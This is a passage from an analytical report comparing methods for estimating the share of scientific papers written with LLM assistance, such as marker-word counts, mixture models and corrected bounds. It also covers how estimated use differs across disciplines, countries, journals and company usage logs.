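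Geng and colleagues later extended this approach to several models and two prompts, estimating how much of the text resembled the output of each combination. The estimates were close to zero before ChatGPT, as they should be, but they varied with the choice of words used to make them. They fluctuated more with 126 very common words, such as "the", than with 2,741 words of all kinds. Geng and colleagues cite an argument that an accurate figure for LLM use may be impossible to obtain because there are so many models and uses.

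Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, apply the mixture model to individual papers to estimate each one's share of AI-written sentences. They cite the earlier finding of errors below 3.5%, but Liang and colleagues measured those errors on sets of 30,000 sentences. A paper has a few hundred, so the estimate for one paper must be much less certain.

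### The corrected bound

Holzwarth and colleagues avoid imitating LLM text by assuming that every assisted paper contains a marker word. With m set to 1, the equation becomes

β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

Their example is the word "these" in biomedical abstracts from December 2025. Half of the abstracts contained it (q = 0.50), while the trend before ChatGPT predicted a third (p = 0.33), a gap of 0.17. An LLM can only add the word to an abstract that would otherwise lack it, and the predicted share of those is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. Dividing 0.17 by 0.67 gives 0.25, so at least a quarter of abstracts were assisted.

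The formula is equivalent to 1 − (1 − q)/(1 − p), the proportional fall in the share of papers with no marker words. In one of their analyses of full papers, 95% of those from 2025 contained at least one of 251 marker words. Their estimate of 68% implies a baseline of about 84%, so 5% of papers had no marker words, compared with an expected 16% or so, a fall of about two-thirds.

The bound gets closer to the true prevalence as the set of words grows, because nearly every assisted paper will contain at least one word from a large set. If the set is too large, though, nearly every unassisted paper will also contain one, and the estimate becomes unstable. Holzwarth and colleagues try sets of different sizes drawn from Kobak and colleagues' 379 style words, discard estimates with a standard error above 2.5 points, and keep the highest of the rest. They take the baseline from a straight line fitted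 to the years 2018 to 2022.

Applied to the full text of 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, the method gives an estimated AI-assisted share of 52% in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025. For abstracts alone, the estimates are 31%, 53% and 68%.

Holzwarth and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a known prevalence and recovered it to within two percentage points. On the same data, the plain frequency gap was far too low. But the simulation supplied the correct baseline, so it checked the arithmetic without testing the hardest part of the problem, which is estimating that baseline.

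The main weakness is that dividing by 1 − p magnifies any error in the baseline. If human authors in the 251-word example would have reached 90% without AI instead of 84%, the estimate would be 0.05/0.10, or 50%, instead of 68%, so a six-point error in the baseline would have changed the estimate by 18 points.

### The overlap between old and new papers

Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, analyzed the full text of 7.3 million articles published from 2020 to 2025 by Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS. He chose 228 words whose use rose sharply after 2022 and scored each article by how often it used them. He estimated that 12% of articles showed LLM influence in 2023 and 57% in 2025. The scores indicated anything from slight traces of LLM use to articles mostly or entirely written by an LLM.

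According to Holzwarth and colleagues, the method compares the distribution of these scores before and after 2022. Many recent articles have scores that were common before ChatGPT, so the two curves overlap. In its simplest form, the estimate is the part of the new curve that lies outside the old one:

estimated share = 1 − (area shared by the two curves)

Siler's method measures how often the words occur relative to the article's length, so a longer article does not automatically look more assisted.

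Holzwarth and colleagues object that the calculation is right only if human and LLM-assisted articles never have the same score. Some people have always used "crucial" and "comprehensive" a lot, and some assisted papers contain few such words. In the simple form above, the estimate equals the true prevalence multiplied by the share of the assisted curve that lies outside the human one. If a quarter of the assisted curve overlapped with the human curve and the true prevalence were 76%, the estimate would be 57%. Siler's figure is therefore probably too low, by an amount that depends on how distinctive assisted writing is.

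### Anchoring the estimate on authors who declare

The few authors who declare their LLM use provide real examples of assisted papers, which removes the need to guess at prompts. Saad and Ting used 392 of them in a study of 207,111 astronomy papers from 2015 to mid-2026. They counted 38 marker words in each paper and modelled the counts as follows:

expected count, unassisted paper = length × baseline rate

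expected count, assisted paper = length × baseline rate × E

The model is Bayesian, so it combines the data with stated prior assumptions and produces a range of plausible values. Prevalence is the average probability that a paper was assisted. LLM help multiplies the use of marker words by a factor E, which can change from one quarter to the next. The baseline rate of these words can differ between subfields and change over time.

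Word counts alone can't separate E, the effect of LLM use on a paper's wording, from the share of assisted papers, because many lightly affected papers can produce the same total as a few heavily affected ones. The wording of papers that declare LLM use shows roughly how large E is. Papers from before 2020 are treated as unassisted, and later papers without a declaration may be either assisted or unassisted.

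The estimated share of assisted papers is 20% for 2024, 54% for 2025 (95% interval 46% to 62%) and 87% for the first half of 2026. A simple calculation gives a similar figure for 2025. Marker words were 2.6 times as common that year as before 2020, and dividing that rise by the corresponding rise in declared papers gives 61%.

When Saad and Ting removed the declared papers from the model and ran it on ten neutral words, such as "galaxy" and "redshift", it put 57% of papers in the assisted group. These words have nothing to do with LLM style, so LLM use could not explain the result. The model had split ordinary variation into two groups.

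The method depends on declared papers using marker words at about the same rate as undeclared assisted papers. If declared papers use them at twice the rate, the 2025 estimate rises by 22 points, and if they use them at half the rate, it falls by four. As the previous section noted, authors who drafted with an LLM seem less likely to declare it than those who only edited with one, so the declared papers are probably not a representative sample. If drafting leaves more marker words than editing, the true figure would be somewhat lower than the estimate.

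Most of Saad and Ting's tests of other assumptions use a faster approximation, which gives 67% for 2025 instead of the headline 54%. With E fixed over time, the approximation gives 56%, a fall of 11 points from 67%. With a flat baseline as well, it gives 61%. Counting papers with any marker word, regardless of how often it appears, gives 47%. A list of 34 marker words drawn from astronomy papers gives 80%, which suggests that the standard list, borrowed from biomedicine and computer science, misses some LLM use in astronomy.

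### A baseline that nobody can observe

All five approaches require an estimate of how people would write today without LLMs. Saad and Ting show how much this estimate affects the result by trying three. If the slow rise in marker words before 2020 continued, 54% of papers were assisted in 2025. If the rise stopped in 2020, the figure is about 80%, because the model then attributes the whole later increase to LLMs. A baseline that follows the drift of neutral words gives a figure in between. They prefer the continuing trend, which gives the lowest figure, because nothing in the earlier data suggests that the rise was about to stop.

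Some evidence suggests that extrapolation works over short periods. Geng and colleagues fitted straight lines to word frequencies up to 2021, and the lines predicted the first ten months of 2022 reasonably well. Extrapolating from 2022 to 2026 is a much longer step, and it can't be tested because all the unassisted text from those years is mixed with assisted text.

LLMs can also change the baseline. Authors who pick up "underscore" from their reading raise p and make every estimate too high. Saad and Ting's neutral words stayed between 0.98 and 1.08 times their expected frequency in 2025 and 2026. This rules out a general shift in vocabulary, but authors could still have picked up the marker words in particular.

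The declared papers do not help here, because they show how assisted authors write but not how unassisted authors would write. As assisted and unassisted writing become more alike, small errors in the baseline matter more. Suppose an LLM multiplies the use of marker words by 1.5, and these words appear 45% more often than the assumed baseline. The estimated share of assisted papers is then 0.45/0.5, or 90%. If the true baseline is 5% higher than assumed, the marker words are only 38% above it and the estimate falls to 76%. With a multiplier of 3.5, the same error would lower a 50% estimate to 46%. Collecting more papers would not reduce this error.

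### Long papers and the test with neutral words

A long paper is more likely than a short one to contain any given word at least once. If a word occurs once in every 5,000 words on average, about 59% of 4,500-word papers will contain it, compared with 72% of 6,400-word papers. According to Saad and Ting, the length of the typical astronomy paper grew by about that much between 2015 and 2025. With a flat baseline, the corrected bound would estimate a prevalence of 32% from this difference, even if nobody had used an LLM.

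Saad and Ting tested the corrected bound on the full text of astronomy papers. For 2025, it gave 47% with their 38 marker words, 51% with the ten neutral words, and a similar number with 15 ordinary words such as "significant" and "considerable". For these papers, the method therefore can't separate LLM use from growth in length, and its rough agreement with Saad and Ting's own 54% doesn't confirm either estimate.

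The baseline in the corrected bound follows the trend before ChatGPT, so it should account for some of any steady growth in length. But the neutral words are so common that a small error in the baseline can cause a large error in the estimate. If the baseline predicts that 98% of papers will contain one of them and 99% do, the estimate is 0.01/0.02, or 50%.

The test used astronomy papers, whereas the 89% estimate is for biomedical papers. Holzwarth and colleagues' random 255-word excerpts partly avoid the risk that longer papers inflate the estimate, because the excerpts are all about the same length. In December 2025, the estimate was 40% for excerpts from anywhere in the main text and 89% for whole papers.

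The two numbers can both be right, because an author may use an LLM for only part of a paper. But 40% is the share of passages with a trace of LLM use, and it doesn't measure how many papers contain such a passage. Excerpts from a single section give a firmer minimum, because a paper with one assisted passage is an assisted paper. The estimate for discussion sections was 68%, so at least about 68% of biomedical papers were assisted in December 2025, if the baseline is right. It is hard to tell how much of the gap between 68% and 89% reflects LLM use and how much reflects text length.

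Counting marker words per thousand words, as Siler does and as Saad and Ting do, accounts for document length more directly. When Saad and Ting applied their model to the abstracts of the same astronomy papers, they estimated a share of 75% for 2025, with an interval from 59% to 91%. The interval is wide because abstracts have few words, but it overlaps with the one for full text. They conclude that document length caused much of the earlier disagreement between studies of abstracts and studies of full papers.

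### Marker words that fade

*Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) reports that "delve" and "intricate" became rarer once they were known as signs of LLM use. Saad and Ting see the same pattern in astronomy, where "delve" peaked in 2024 while "underscore" and "notably" were still rising in 2026. Their estimate of E, the multiplier for assisted papers, fell from 3.5 in early 2023 to 1.5 in 2026.

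Telltale words become less common partly because authors delete them and partly because newer models use them less. When Geng and colleagues had several generations of models rewrite the same abstracts, the newer ones no longer favoured "delve" and "intricate". "Furthermore" rose sharply in real abstracts and has since fallen almost back to its earlier trend. This fits their finding that GPT-5 nano, unlike the other models they tested, has no strong preference for it. "Together" became rarer and then more common, probably because older and newer models use it differently. In titles, "via" and "beyond" started to exceed their expected frequency only in 2025.

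If marker words become less common in assisted papers, a large increase in LLM use can go undetected. Suppose 20% of papers are assisted and LLMs multiply the frequency of marker words by 3.5. Marker words are then 50% more common overall than they would otherwise be. If all papers are assisted and the multiplier is 1.5, the overall increase is the same. A researcher who assumed a constant multiplier would conclude that use had not changed, when it had grown fivefold.

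How far the markers have faded depends on the baseline. Saad and Ting also report a simpler ratio, in which declared papers from 2026 use marker words at nearly three times their background rate. The figure of 1.5 is lower, probably because the model assumes that unassisted authors also use these words more each year.

Researchers can choose new words, as Geng and colleagues do with "the" and "of", which most LLMs use less than people do. Gray points out that authors may find it harder to hide a shortage of common words than to delete a rare one, but his own method can't use such words because it counts papers that contain a word and can't count missing ones. But if researchers pick the words that rose most in 2025 and use them to estimate prevalence in 2025, chance increases will inflate the result. Saad and Ting chose their astronomy list from 2023 and 2024 only, and 32 of its 34 words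 were still more than 20% above their baselines in 2025 and 2026.

### Why the estimates conflict

| Estimator | What it counts | Material | 2024 | 2025 | Latest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency gap (Kobak and colleagues) | Abstracts, at least | PubMed | 13.5% | | |
| Frequency gap (Gray) | Full papers, at least | Dimensions | 12% | | |
| Mixture model (Liang and colleagues) | Sentences in abstracts | Computer science on arXiv | 22.5% (September) | | |
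| Corrected bound (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Abstracts | PubMed Central | 31% | 53% | 68% (December 2025) |
| Corrected bound (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Full papers | PubMed Central | 52% | 77% | 89% (December 2025) |
| Overlap (Siler) | Full papers | Four publishers | 36% | 57% | |
| Anchored mixture (Saad and Ting) | Full papers | Astronomy on arXiv | 20% | 54% | 87% (first half of 2026) |

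In the 2024 biomedical figures, most of the disagreement comes from the choice of formula and from whether abstracts or full papers are counted. The frequency gap gives 13.5% of abstracts and the corrected bound gives 31%. The collections are similar, so most of this difference is due to the formula. When Holzwarth and colleagues move from abstracts to full papers, the estimate rises from 31% to 52%. Some of that rise is genuine, and some may come from the effect of length on word counts.

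Estimates also differ because they draw on different material and cover different dates. Journal articles lag behind preprints, and figures for a full year are lower than those for its last month. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate for full papers is 77% for all of 2025 and 89% for December, so a comparison with Saad and Ting's 54% for 2025 should use the 77%.

Gray's 12% and Siler's 36% both cover full papers from 2024 across many disciplines, so differences in method probably explain more of the gap than differences in sample. Gray requires two marker words from a short list and subtracts a high baseline. His figure is a conservative minimum, as is Kobak and colleagues' 13.5%. Neither figure is evidence that five in six papers were written without an LLM.

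The estimates agree much more closely on growth. Between 2023 and 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate for full papers rose from 19% to 77%, and Siler's rose from 12% to 57%. Saad and Ting's rose from 20% to 54% in a single year. Their model doesn't allow prevalence to fall from one quarter to the next, but removing that rule changes the 2025 estimate by less than a percentage point. To produce such increases unaided, writers would have had to change their use of style words far faster than they did at any time in the ten years before ChatGPT.

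## How use differs between disciplines

Computer scientists took up LLMs for writing earlier than most researchers, and studies of papers from 2024 found much higher use among them than in most other fields. Broader evidence places social and environmental scientists among the heaviest users too. These results can't be combined into one ranking, because two estimation methods can give very different percentages for the same field. A single study can still rank fields correctly if its percentages are all too high or all too low by about the same amount.

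### The lead of computer science in 2024

Liang and colleagues used a mixture model to estimate the share of sentences that an LLM had substantially changed. They compared five fields on arXiv with biology preprints from bioRxiv and articles from 15 Nature portfolio journals, and found a gap in LLM use in September 2024.

| Group | Abstracts, Nov 2022 | Abstracts, Sep 2024 | Introductions, Sep 2024 |
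|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.4% | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 2.9% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Nature portfolio | 3.4% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Mathematics | 2.5% | 7.7% | 4.1% |

The false positives of November 2022 are similar in all four groups, so they can't account for the differences two years later. Sampling error can't account for the gap between the two highest estimates for abstracts, since the 95% interval runs from 21.7% to 23.3% in computer science and from 16.7% to 19.3% in electrical engineering. The estimates for abstracts in mathematics and the Nature portfolio are too close to separate, but the share in mathematics introductions was less than half that in Nature portfolio introductions. Estimates for statistics, physics and biology preprints grew more slowly than those for electrical engineering but faster than those for mathematics.

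Liang and colleagues fitted a separate model to each group, so a word that is ordinary in one field does not count as a sign of LLM use there. But their estimate mostly leaves out grammar corrections, so a field where nearly all authors used LLMs, but mainly to correct grammar, would still rank low.

A separate method gives a similar result within biomedicine. From changes in word frequencies, Kobak and colleagues estimated that at least about 20% of 2024 abstracts in computational fields were written with LLM help, compared with at least 13.5% of all PubMed abstracts.

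These rankings are now mostly out of date. Saad and Ting estimate that the share of AI-assisted papers in astronomy more than quadrupled between 2024 and the first half of 2026. With growth that fast, a field that was far behind in September 2024 may have caught up since.

### High rates in the social and environmental sciences

Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, searched for 12 words treated as markers of LLM use in Scopus, a citation database that sorts papers into 27 subject areas. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of papers with "underscore" in the title, abstract or keywords grew by 3,580% in computer science, 3,470% in engineering and 3,300% in mathematics. Growth in marker words was below 500% in areas such as psychology, the social sciences, and arts and humanities. They conclude that LLM use in writing is strongest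 in science and engineering.

Ranking disciplines by the share of papers that contain these words gives nearly the opposite order. In 2024, "underscore" appeared in 3.84% of environmental science papers and about 3.5% of papers in economics, psychology, the social sciences and business. It appeared in only 1.26% of mathematics papers and 1.49% of physics and astronomy papers. "Delve" was most common in business and in arts and humanities, at 1.67% each, compared with 0.72% in mathematics.

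The growth rate of a word is a poor guide to LLM use because it depends on how rare the word was before. If authors in two fields use an LLM on 30% of their abstracts, and it adds "underscore" to one in ten of those, the share of abstracts containing the word rises by three percentage points in both fields. The word would become 76 times as common in a field where 0.04% of abstracts already had it, but 11 times as common in a field where 0.3% did, even though LLM use is the same in both.

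Ranking fields by their 2024 shares has a different flaw, because fields that used a word more before ChatGPT mostly still use it more. The rise in percentage points, which is the frequency gap assuming a flat baseline, is a better measure than the 2024 share or the growth ratio. For "underscore", the rise was 3.6 points in environmental science and about 1.2 points in mathematics, although the word became 15 times as common in environmental science and 34 times as common in mathematics.

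Even this comparison assumes that LLMs add the word equally often in every field. Kousha and Thelwall give "These findings underscore the importance" as a typical use. That sentence fits easily in an abstract about river pollution but may not fit in one announcing a theorem, so counts of single words could understate LLM use in mathematics. Liang and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because it models LLM writing separately for each field, and it still found the least LLM use in mathematics.

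Kousha and Thelwall's choice of words could also favour environmental science, since five of the 12 came from a search of papers in that area. But this can't explain the high rate of "underscore", which they took from earlier studies.

The full text of articles from the publisher MDPI shows a similar pattern. In 1.25 million articles published from 2021 to 2025, 80 possible marker words suggest lower LLM use in the life sciences and higher use in the social sciences, electronic engineering and environmental science. Differences between publishers' rules and procedures can't explain this ranking because all the articles come from one publisher, but researchers who publish with MDPI may not be typical of their fields.

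Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 77% of biomedical papers were AI-assisted in 2025. The life sciences could still rank low because other fields may have even higher shares.

### Economics, the humanities and law

The best-known figures for economics are low. Kousha and Thelwall cite Feyzollahi and Rafizadeh, who examined 30,000 abstracts from 25 leading economics journals and found that LLM-associated words rose from 2.8% in 2023 to 6.7% in 2024. The 6.7% cannot be compared directly with Liang and colleagues' 22.5% for computer science, because the two teams measured different things, and one used journal articles while the other used preprints. In Scopus, where the same search covers every field, economics was close to the top for the word "underscore".

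There is little evidence on LLM use in humanities papers. The high rate of "delve" in Scopus is weak evidence, because humanities scholars already used the word more than most authors. Words such as "nuance" and "intricate" are also common in literary criticism and history, which makes it harder to tell LLM text from the author's own. Humanities researchers were enthusiastic in the Springer Nature survey, but it measured attitudes and did not examine papers.

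Evidence is missing for law and philosophy. Scopus files law under the social sciences and philosophy under arts and humanities, so Kousha and Thelwall's subject areas don't separate out either one. The other estimates draw on arXiv, bioRxiv and PubMed, which hold very little of either. Scholars in these fields also write many books and often publish in languages other than English, where lists of English marker words are useless. An average for "the humanities" would probably hide large differences, such as those between analytic philosophers who write short articles in English and historians who write monographs in Italian.

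### Differences inside one discipline

Use can vary widely within a single discipline. Saad and Ting estimated the share of LLM-assisted papers in eight subject classes of astronomy in 2025, and the results ranged from 44% in instrumentation to 65% in cosmology. Their model gives each class its own normal rate of marker words and its own LLM multiplier, so a long-standing preference for "robust" among cosmologists should not raise that field's estimate.

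The true spread could be wider, because the model pulls the estimate for a class with few papers towards the average for all of astronomy. This keeps a handful of unusual papers from producing an extreme result, but it also makes the classes look more alike. The class estimates must also be less certain than the estimate for the whole discipline, whose interval is already 16 points wide.

A spread of 21 points means a discipline's figure depends on which subfields the sample contains. A study of physics that drew mainly on cosmology could give a much higher number than one that drew mainly on detector design, even with the same estimator and period.

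### How slow review makes a field look late

If researchers date papers by publication, a field with slow review will seem to have adopted LLMs later than one with fast review, even if authors in both fields started using them at the same time.

Astronomy illustrates the size of this effect because Saad and Ting date each paper by its first submission to arXiv. Their estimates of LLM use in astronomy are about 20% for 2024 and 54% for 2025. If researchers in another field used LLMs at the same rate as astronomers, but their papers were published a year after submission and dated by publication, the 2025 estimate for that field would be about 20%. The two fields would appear to be 34 points apart despite identical use.

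Real delays are shorter in many fields, and revision weakens the effect. An author who submitted an unassisted manuscript in 2023 might revise it with an LLM in 2024, so the published article would show some later use. The effect is greatest when use is rising steeply and disappears once use levels off, so it distorts comparisons for 2024 and 2025 far more than it will for later years if growth stops.

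The way a database dates papers can also affect comparisons between disciplines. Kousha and Thelwall found that marker words rose a little in most databases in 2023 and much more in 2024. In OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, they rose in 2023 but not in 2024. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that OpenAlex uses the earliest date it finds, often that of a preprint, and so can run about a year ahead of the others. This would shift dates more in computer science, where preprints are common, than in much of the humanities, where they are rare.

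The share of papers found to contain a word also depends on how much of each paper is searched. In 2024, "underscore" appeared in about 20% of papers in PubMed Central and 11% in Dimensions, where the searches covered some or all of the full text. It appeared in 2.9% of papers in Scopus, where the searches covered only titles, abstracts and keywords. A researcher who compared medical papers in PubMed Central with sociology papers in Scopus would find the word about seven times as common in medicine, mainly because the search covered much more of each medical paper.

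Slow journals can't explain why mathematics was so far behind computer science in Liang and colleagues' study, because both groups were arXiv preprints. The study's Nature portfolio articles, however, had already been through review. That delay probably explains part of the gap between the Nature journals and the preprint servers, but it is hard to tell how much, since professional editors may also remove some LLM wording.

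### What usage logs add

AI companies can see what researchers do with their models without waiting for papers to appear or searching them for marker words. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI in Science* that published records arrive late and track adoption imperfectly. Their September 2026 study draws on about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, a survey of more than 600 scientists and a list of over 2,600 specialized AI models. The interactions come from two weeks in April, according to Axios' *Google* (2026).

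Codreanu and colleagues identified scientists by removing conversations unrelated to work, keeping those that matched occupations in which research is common, and then using another classifier to pick out scientific work. Scientists used Gemini more than their share of employment would predict, and nearly half of those surveyed used some form of AI every day. They used general LLMs for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialized models for tasks such as prediction and simulation. Codreanu and colleagues also report that work is piling up in physical experiments and checking, which suggests that LLMs can do less in laboratory fields than in computational ones.

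Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists worked in biology, chemistry and materials science, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics and physics, so the study doesn't cover medicine, the social sciences or the humanities. The main uses were reading and learning (28% of the average scientist's messages) and writing and communication (27%), according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study. Scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer after 38% of writing requests, a higher share than for any other activity.

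The OpenAI sample can't show what share of scientists use LLMs, because everyone in it had signed up for the company's academic plan. As 许 (2026) reports in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, critics also pointed out that OpenAI's team sorted the messages with automatic tools without reading them, which protected privacy but prevented manual checks.

The most detailed figures by field come from Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which covers 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026, all from personal accounts. Computer science accounted for 11.9% of sessions in the general Claude apps, engineering for 8.4% and medicine for 7.7%. 박 (2026) summarises the results in Korean in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*.

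Anthropic's researchers compared each field's share of sessions with its share of the world's researchers. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of researchers but had nearly three times that share of sessions. Mathematics, statistics and the social sciences were also overrepresented, while chemistry and medicine were underrepresented. In Claude Code, the company's programming tool, computer science had 32.7% of sessions, and most of the social sciences and humanities had few.

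Drafting manuscripts was the most common single task in the general apps, at 18.6% of sessions. Writing and communication overall made up 32% of those sessions but only 16% of scientists' research time. Gathering data takes up 28.6% of research time but made up only 11.5% of sessions. This helps explain why chemists and doctors, who do much of their work at a bench or with patients, use Claude less than expected for their numbers.

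These are counts of sessions, so a few very active mathematicians could put their field above its expected share. The classifier also assigned the right field to only 83% of 5,000 artificial transcripts. Its errors should blur differences between fields more often than create them, and the main results barely changed when the researchers kept only the sessions classified with the highest confidence.

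All three companies studied their own products. Each has a commercial interest in showing that scientists find its model useful, and none can see what its users do with a rival's model. If Claude attracts more programmers than ChatGPT does, for example, a field's share of Claude sessions would partly reflect which product its researchers chose. The logs also cover many uses that don't affect a paper's wording, such as debugging code or summarising an article. They can show which fields use LLMs, but not what share of each field's papers were written with LLM assistance.

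### Why some fields use LLMs more

| Evidence | Material | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Abstracts, September 2024 | Computer science, electrical engineering | Mathematics, Nature portfolio |
| Kousha and Thelwall | Scopus papers with "underscore", 2024 | Environmental science, economics, psychology, social sciences, business | Mathematics, physics and astronomy, dentistry |
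| Marker words in MDPI articles | Full texts, 2021–2025 | Social sciences, electronic engineering, environmental science | Life sciences |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy papers, 2025 | Cosmology | Instrumentation |
| Anthropic | Claude sessions relative to number of researchers, August–September 2026 | Computer science, mathematics, statistics, social sciences | Chemistry, medicine |

Familiarity with AI explains computer science's early lead well, since the people who build LLMs were among the first to use them. In Anthropic's data, specialists in AI and machine learning make up 1.2% of the world's researchers but still account for 5% of the sessions in the general apps.

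Familiarity with machine learning is a poor explanation for the high rates in environmental and social science, where few authors have training in it. It also fits badly with the results for astronomy, where cosmology had the highest estimate of Saad and Ting's eight classes, above statistics and machine learning. Familiarity probably affects how early a field starts using the tools, and this advantage should shrink as chatbots become ordinary office software.

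Evidence from other fields counts against the common explanation that formulas cause the low figures in mathematics. The reasoning is that a paper made up largely of equations has less prose for an LLM to improve, and that authors may not trust a model to translate a complicated formula without damaging it. But electrical engineering papers are full of equations, and the field had the second-highest LLM use in Liang and colleagues' study. Saad and Ting removed the mathematics before counting words and still found the highest share in cosmology, which also uses many formulas. The life sciences had low rates in the MDPI articles even though formulas are much rarer there.

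Mathematicians' habits may affect their use of AI more than their notation does. In the Springer Nature survey, they were more likely than other researchers to say they had no plans to use AI, and the *Annals of Mathematics* refuses papers generated with it. Yet the logs from 2026 show heavy use of Claude in mathematics, and mathematicians in OpenAI's survey were at least as optimistic as computer scientists. According to 智东西's summary, 31% of respondents in mathematics and statistics expected AI to shorten a ten-year discovery to three years or less, compared with 28% in computer science and 10% in engineering. Only about 250 people answered across all fields, so each percentage describes a small group, and all of them had chosen to join an AI programme.

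At least two explanations could reconcile the low figures for mathematics in 2024 with the heavy use in 2026. Mathematicians may have adopted LLMs late but quickly, or they may use them mainly to search for arguments and check proofs while still writing their own prose. Applying Liang and colleagues' method to recent mathematics papers would help to decide between these explanations.

The pace of publication could affect the differences between fields in two ways. Slow review makes a field look like a late adopter, as in the astronomy example, though this is partly an artifact of how papers are dated. Authors in a fast-moving field may also have a real reason to write faster. Liang and colleagues suggest this for computer science, where abstracts had a higher share of LLM-modified sentences when the first author had posted three or more preprints in a year than when they had posted fewer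 (22.9% against 20.0%). That difference is small beside the gap of almost 15 points between computer science and mathematics, so pressure to publish quickly may add to computer science's lead but is unlikely to be the main cause.

Fields also differ in who writes their papers and where they publish. A field whose authors more often write in a second language could have a higher estimated rate of LLM use, even if authors with the same background used LLMs equally in every field.

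## Which authors, journals and parts of a paper show the most use

### Country and language

Estimates of LLM use in biomedical papers vary about threefold between countries. Holzwarth and colleagues applied their corrected bound to the full text of papers from 2025, grouped by the country of the first author's institution, and got estimates from 28% for the UK to 85% for South Korea. The pooled estimate was 37% for native English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa, the UK and the US) and 72% for the rest of the world.

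| Country | Assisted papers, 2025 | Standard error (points) | Papers with a marker word in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 85% | 2 | 72% |
| China | 82% | 2 | 75% |
| Taiwan | 80% | 4 | 77% |
| Iran | 78% | 3 | 68% |
| Spain | 70% | 7 | 86% |
| India | 69% | 5 | 86% |
| Italy | 61% | 5 | 85% |
| Japan | 55% | 4 | 68% |
| Germany | 53% | 4 | 90% |
| United States | 39% | 5 | 93% |
| France | 33% | 11 | 88% |
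| Australia | 31% | 11 | 91% |
| United Kingdom | 28% | 7 | 91% |
| English-speaking countries, pooled | 37% | 3 | 92% |
| All other countries, pooled | 72% | 2 | 79% |

Language can't be the only influence. Japan's estimate is 30 points below South Korea's, although English is about equally foreign to both. A survey by Amano and colleagues found that Japanese scientists tended to pay professional editors before LLMs existed, which may be one reason for the gap. The method may also miss more use in Japan, because it counts every paper without a marker word as unassisted, and 14% of Japanese papers had no marker words in 2025, compared with 3% of Chinese ones. France's low figure has a standard error of 11 points, so its true value could be close to Germany's. Siler found that both a region's economic development and its linguistic closeness to English mattered.

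The lowest estimates are the most sensitive to errors in the predicted share of papers without marker words. About 4% of the 2025 papers from English-speaking countries contained none of the 251 marker words in this analysis. An estimate of 37% implies that the trend before ChatGPT predicted about 6%. If that prediction were wrong by one percentage point, the estimate could be as low as 25% or as high as 46%. The same error would change the estimate for the other countries by less than two points, because the trend there predicted that about 18% of papers would have no marker words.

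A wrong baseline still probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For English-speaking countries to reach 72%, about 14% of their papers would have had to lack marker words if LLMs didn't exist, but the actual share in 2022 was 8%.

The size of the gap also depends on the field. Liang and colleagues compared preprints from North America, China, continental Europe and the UK up to September 2024. In biology, the share of LLM-modified sentences was somewhat higher for China and continental Europe than for North America and the UK. In computer science, all four regions ended up with similar shares. Africa and South America had too few papers to include.

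All these studies use the country of an author's institution as a stand-in for the author's language, so a Chinese postdoc in Boston counts as American. If three in ten first authors in the English-speaking countries learned English as a second language and used LLMs at the 72% rate, the rate among native speakers would be about 22%, and the gap between native and non-native speakers would be 50 points instead of 35.

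### Do native speakers delete the telltale words?

Kobak and colleagues point out that native English speakers may use LLMs as often as non-native speakers but be better at noticing and removing wording that sounds unnatural. Counts of marker words would then understate LLM use in English-speaking countries.

The pooled estimates show how much deletion this would take. If 72% of papers from English-speaking countries were really assisted and the method detected only 37%, about half of the assisted papers would have to be no more likely to contain a marker word than unassisted ones. Their authors would need to remove only the marker words the LLM had added, not all 251. That would take a lot of careful editing, but it isn't impossible.

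Survey data help test this explanation because deleting marker words from a paper doesn't affect survey answers. In the survey by Mohammadi and colleagues, researchers in some non-Western countries reported the highest adoption.

Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, found a similar difference within one country. They used Pangram, a commercial classifier, to check the dissertation abstracts of about 226,000 people who completed STEM PhDs at US universities between 2019 and May 2026. AI writing was more common among students from non-English-speaking countries, whom they identified by where the students had gone to high school or taken a first degree.

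Pangram doesn't depend on a fixed list of words, so deleting "delve" would not be enough to avoid detection, although thorough rewriting might be. Some detectors mistake second-language English for AI text, but that is unlikely to explain this result, because Gross and colleagues found no AI writing in dissertations from before 2023.

The computer science preprints are also evidence against deletion as the main explanation. If native speakers habitually removed LLM wording, estimates for North America and the UK should have been lower in computer science too. However, computer science departments in those regions may employ many people who learned English as a second language, which would hide the effect.

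Second-language authors have their own reasons to delete marker words. Lepp and Smith, cited by Liang and colleagues, found that peer reviewers had begun to treat words like "delve" as a hint that an author was not a native speaker, and that authors were trying to remove such words.

Deletion therefore probably explains some, but not most, of the gap between language groups. Surveys, detectors and word counts all show more LLM use in the same group, but they measure different kinds of use, so how much deletion explains is uncertain.

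### Journals, publishers and institutions

Kobak and colleagues used excess vocabulary to estimate the minimum share of 2024 biomedical abstracts processed with large language models, and found that it varied widely between journals. The share was at least 21% for MDPI journals and 20% for Frontiers journals, compared with 10% for the Nature family and 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined. It was at least 25% in MDPI's *Sensors* and 20% in *Cureus*, a Springer Nature journal with a simplified review process.

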